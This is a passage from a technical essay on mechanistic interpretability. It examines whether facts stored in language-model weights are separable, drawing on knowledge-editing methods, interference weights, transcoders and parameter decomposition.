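Language models have routes to a fact that a single edit can miss. Meng and colleagues note that editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change the answer when the question starts from Seattle, so changing both takes two edits. Their method, ROME, also changes only one layer, although their tracing found that a range of middle layers takes part in recall, so the other layers may still supply the old answer. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that an edit aimed at one task may leave the fact intact in others, though they didn't edit facts to test this. They did find that step-by-step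 reasoning recovers some of the accuracy lost when a task's components are removed. For the countries of landmarks in Gemma 2 9B, the removal reduced accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, and by 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first.

Some methods are designed to override the original fact. LightEdit, which Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) present in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, retrieves the new fact, adds it to the question, and lowers the probability of the model's original answer as the model generates its response. This passes the usual tests for successful editing, but it does not show whether the original fact is separable in the weights.

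A failed edit is equally ambiguous. The facts may be inseparable, or the method may be inadequate. Fine-tuning and sequential MEMIT both failed on a model that another method edited successfully. A failure would be evidence for the strongest claim only if someone proved that no change to the weights would work, as has been proved for the three answers of the six-weight network. For a language model, researchers can at most report that good methods keep failing.

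Testing holism would require a different kind of edit, one that removes a fact without supplying a new one. The experimenter would have to check that the model no longer produced the fact in any format, even after reasoning. They would then have to repeat this for many other facts, in any order, without having to recalculate each removal to account for earlier ones. ROME as it stands fails the last condition because its correction depends on what the current matrix returns for the key.

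### Looking for the fact in the neurons

Working out how a model looks up a fact directly from its weights could avoid these ambiguities. Nanda and colleagues attempted this in *Fact Finding* (2023), before most of the editing results above. They traced how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays to a few early MLP layers at the last token of the athlete's name. After those layers, a simple linear test could identify the sport from the activations.

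The project stalled on the intermediate step, the lookup, which was spread over many neurons. The team tried simple explanations of what each neuron did, but these failed. They came to suspect that there may be little to find at the level of individual neurons. Nothing about the name Michael Jordan implies basketball, so a network that memorizes such pairs needs no meaningful intermediate steps and can use any combination of neurons that distinguishes the names.

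The facts may still be separable. Neurons, like the single weights of the linear associator, may be the wrong units for dividing up what the network has stored.

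## Reading weights through the features found in activations

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that attention heads and whole layers, like neurons, fail to match distinct functions. This failure is the best reason to think sparse dictionary learning can help explain the weights. If the features it finds in activations are better units than neurons, an investigator can use them as coordinates for reading the weights.

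### Feature-to-feature weights

An ordinary weight connects one unit to another. A feature-to-feature weight connects two features in the same way. Let *W* be the weight matrix between two layers, with no nonlinear step in between. Let *dⱼ* be the direction of feature *j* in the input layer, and *eᵢ* the reading direction of feature *i* in the output layer, which is the vector whose dot product with the layer's activations measures that feature. The weight from feature *j* to feature *i* is

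*wᵢⱼ* = *eᵢ*ᵀ*Wdⱼ*

If the input vector is *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, the reading for output feature *i* is *f*₁*wᵢ*₁ + *f*₂*wᵢ*₂ + …. A table of these weights therefore gives the same readings as *W*, provided the features account for the whole input vector.

In the linear associator, this change of coordinates works very well. Its rows of weights, (0.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5), have no obvious meaning. With the three keys as input features, and (½, ½) and (½, −½) as reading directions, they become:

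| Reading direction | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, −½) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Item 1 affects only the first output feature, while items 2 and 3 push the second in opposite directions.

Reading the associator this way requires its keys, and a dictionary learned from activations can supply candidates. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a weight matrix can be split in many ways and that the model's activations help show which split it uses. This is a good reason to think that a dictionary can tell us about weights as well as activations. But the reading depends on having the right dictionary, and dictionaries vary with the random seed, their size and the text used to learn them, so two dictionaries would give different tables for the same *W*.

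### A hundred million entries from a million weights

If each layer has 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, *W* has one million weights, but the table has 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million entries. All the entries are determined by the one million weights, so at most one in a hundred can be set independently.

Suppose also that the network needs to connect each input feature to one output feature with a weight of 1, and that *W* is the sum of the 10,000 outer products that make these connections, with random directions of length 1. Every other entry in the table should be zero, but each is a sum of thousands of small overlaps and is typically about 0.11 in size, much like the noise in the memory with 10,000 facts. The intended entries stand out because they are close to 1. But if the network also had a real connection with a weight of 0.3, about 300,000 of the unintended entries would be larger.

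Researchers at Anthropic call such by-products interference weights. They appear even in the pentagon, whose ten weights produce 25 feature-to-feature weights between the inputs and the outputs. The five that connect a feature to its own output are 1.447, the ten between neighbours are 0.447, and the other ten are −1.171. The negative weights arise only because five directions are squeezed into two dimensions, but someone reading the table might conclude that the network had learned to make certain features suppress one another.

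The crowding also prevents any edit to *W* from changing exactly one entry in the large table, just as no edit could change exactly one of the vectors returned by the memory with 10,000 facts. But subtracting the outer product for one connection removes that connection and barely changes the others, so interference weights don't establish weight-level holism.

### Separating real connections from interference

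In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues treat the toy model as a circuit that should copy each feature to its own output, and propose two definitions of interference weights. The first defines interference as the difference between the actual table and the ideal one the network would have if it didn't need to pack its features. The second counts an entry in the table as interference if deleting that entry alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

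The entry of −1.171 from feature 3 to output 1 of the pentagon is interference by the second definition. When only one feature is active, deleting the entry changes nothing, because ReLU already turns the negative total into zero. When features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, deleting it corrects output 1 from 0 to 1.

Olah and colleagues also trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions from two random starting points. The real connections were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights could not separate them.

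Testing every entry by deletion would take too much compute for a large model, since ten million features at each end would give 100 trillion entries. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that need less compute, such as a connection's average effect on typical inputs. In results they describe as very preliminary, these measures looked more promising for finding the most important connections than for finding all the real ones.

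*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applied the deletion test to a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters, trained on text. Rewriting the model as connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs produced about 331 million weights. In one example, the model has to complete *ACETYLCHOLINE* after the token *IN*. The largest weight on the direct path from *IN* to the outputs favours *utions*, which never follows *IN* in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Both ends of the path are ordinary tokens, so the interference can't be a mistake in a learned dictionary.

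Turner and colleagues also measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. The weights with the largest effects were nearly all helpful, and the weight to *utions* had about a thousandth the effect of the strongest weights from *IN*. Deleting the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Deleting 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1 percent, roughly as many weights as the original model had parameters, made the model perform much worse.

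The remaining table still had many useful connections. From a random sample, Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping 90 percent of the total benefit would take 2.4 percent of the weights, or about eight million, and keeping 99 percent would take 13.6 percent, or about 45 million. Both counts are well above 2.9 million, so the original parameters cannot set all these connections independently. They suspect that other features would give a sparser table, which is plausible but untested.

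The deletion test also helps a little to distinguish what a network has stored from what merely follows from that. A harmful connection such as the one to *utions* is clearly a by-product. A helpful one is harder to classify, because a by-product can also help, as when the network generalizes correctly from chimpanzees to gorillas. The test does not settle whether stored items are separable, because, as Turner and colleagues note, deleting one entry from the table does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

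### Transcoders and what they leave out

The formula for feature-to-feature weights requires a linear path between the features, but the MLP layers of a transformer are nonlinear. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) addresses this problem with transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input. It can then replace the MLP as a wider layer in which only a few features are active at a time.

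Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. If nothing else lies between two features, the weight from the earlier to the later is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. This weight is the same for every input. Multiplying it by the earlier feature's activation on a particular input gives that feature's contribution to the later one.

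In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest they trained for an 18-layer language model had ten million features. When they replaced all the model's MLPs with it, the resulting model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Errors in one layer can also compound in the next.

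To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back what the transcoder missed at each layer and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because of this correction, and they point out that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They also perturb features and compare the effects with their predictions. The two generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations.

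A transcoder's measured accuracy also depends on what it was trained to match. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with their own method on a small language model. The transcoders overfitted to their training objective and performed less well when judged by a different one.

A transcoder can also match a network's outputs while computing them differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each input number. When 5 percent of the training inputs were the same vector, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole vector. The sparsity penalty favors this solution because it activates one feature instead of three, but the original network processes that vector like any other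 input. Olah largely removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the original network's response to small changes in the input.

Another weakness of cross-layer transcoders is that they can leave out the intermediate steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model of true-or-false logic in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations whose output still matches.

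### A separable copy of shared weights

Even a perfect transcoder would not show that the original weights are separable. By design, each transcoder feature has its own encoder and decoder vectors, so anyone can delete one feature and leave the rest, whatever network the transcoder copies. Bushnaq and colleagues add that the wider replacement can implement computations that the original architecture could not represent.

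An example from Olah and colleagues' note on interference weights shows the difference. Two features share one hidden unit with opposite signs, and the network has to double both, which it does with a single weight of 2. Reducing that weight to 1 would stop the doubling of both features, so the weight is not a sum of separate contributions for each. A transcoder could use a separate unit for each feature and still match the network's output whenever only one feature is active. One could then stop either doubling alone, which no change to the shared weight can do, although in the original network one could still change the weights that read out each feature. Olah and colleagues suspect that shared weights are often not sums of per-feature contributions. One might call the weight of 2 a single component that serves both features, but they find this less natural when features share only some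 of their weights.

Transcoders replace a model one layer at a time. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same contents in memory after every step, which leaves little room for different methods. Together with the experiments that disturb features, this is good evidence about what each layer contributes. But the doubling example takes place within a single layer, where the copy and the original can still store things differently.

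Removing parts of the original weights would give more relevant evidence. Cao and colleagues treat a transcoder as one way of splitting a weight matrix into components, and they subtract those components from one attention matrix in Qwen 3 8B. For a chosen output feature, they removed the components with the largest estimated effect on it and measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in the others. Compared with removing random components, this ratio was 2.5 times as high with transcoder components and 6.7 times as high with components from their own method, which learns features and weight components together.

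These edits suggest that features found in activations can guide selective changes to weights. But the removal is far from clean, because the ratio was only about 0.05 for both methods. Cao and colleagues also don't require the components to add up to the original matrix, so a component they subtract may not have been part of it.

### Splitting the original weights

Parameter decomposition does impose that requirement. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for components that sum to the network's parameters, using as few as possible on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues also train the components so that, on each input, any combination of the unneeded ones can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 attention and MLP matrices into outer products. About 10,000 of these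 remained in use, and a typical token needed 205. With all of them present, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Removing random amounts of the unneeded ones raised it to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27 percent of its training. When they searched for the most harmful removals, those found by a short search did moderate damage and those found by a longer one destroyed the predictions, although they argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such search. This method tests weight-level holism more directly than a transcoder does, because it removes parts of the original weights and checks whether the rest still work. The result is evidence of partial separability in a small model, though a component need not correspond to a fact or any other single stored item. More recently, Cao and colleagues decomposed single matrices in the eight-billion-parameter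 Qwen model and all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. On the single matrices they tested in Qwen and in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored near chance for interpretability. But Cao and colleagues' own method drops both the requirement that components sum to the original weights and the training against removals, so its success on larger models is weaker evidence about separability.
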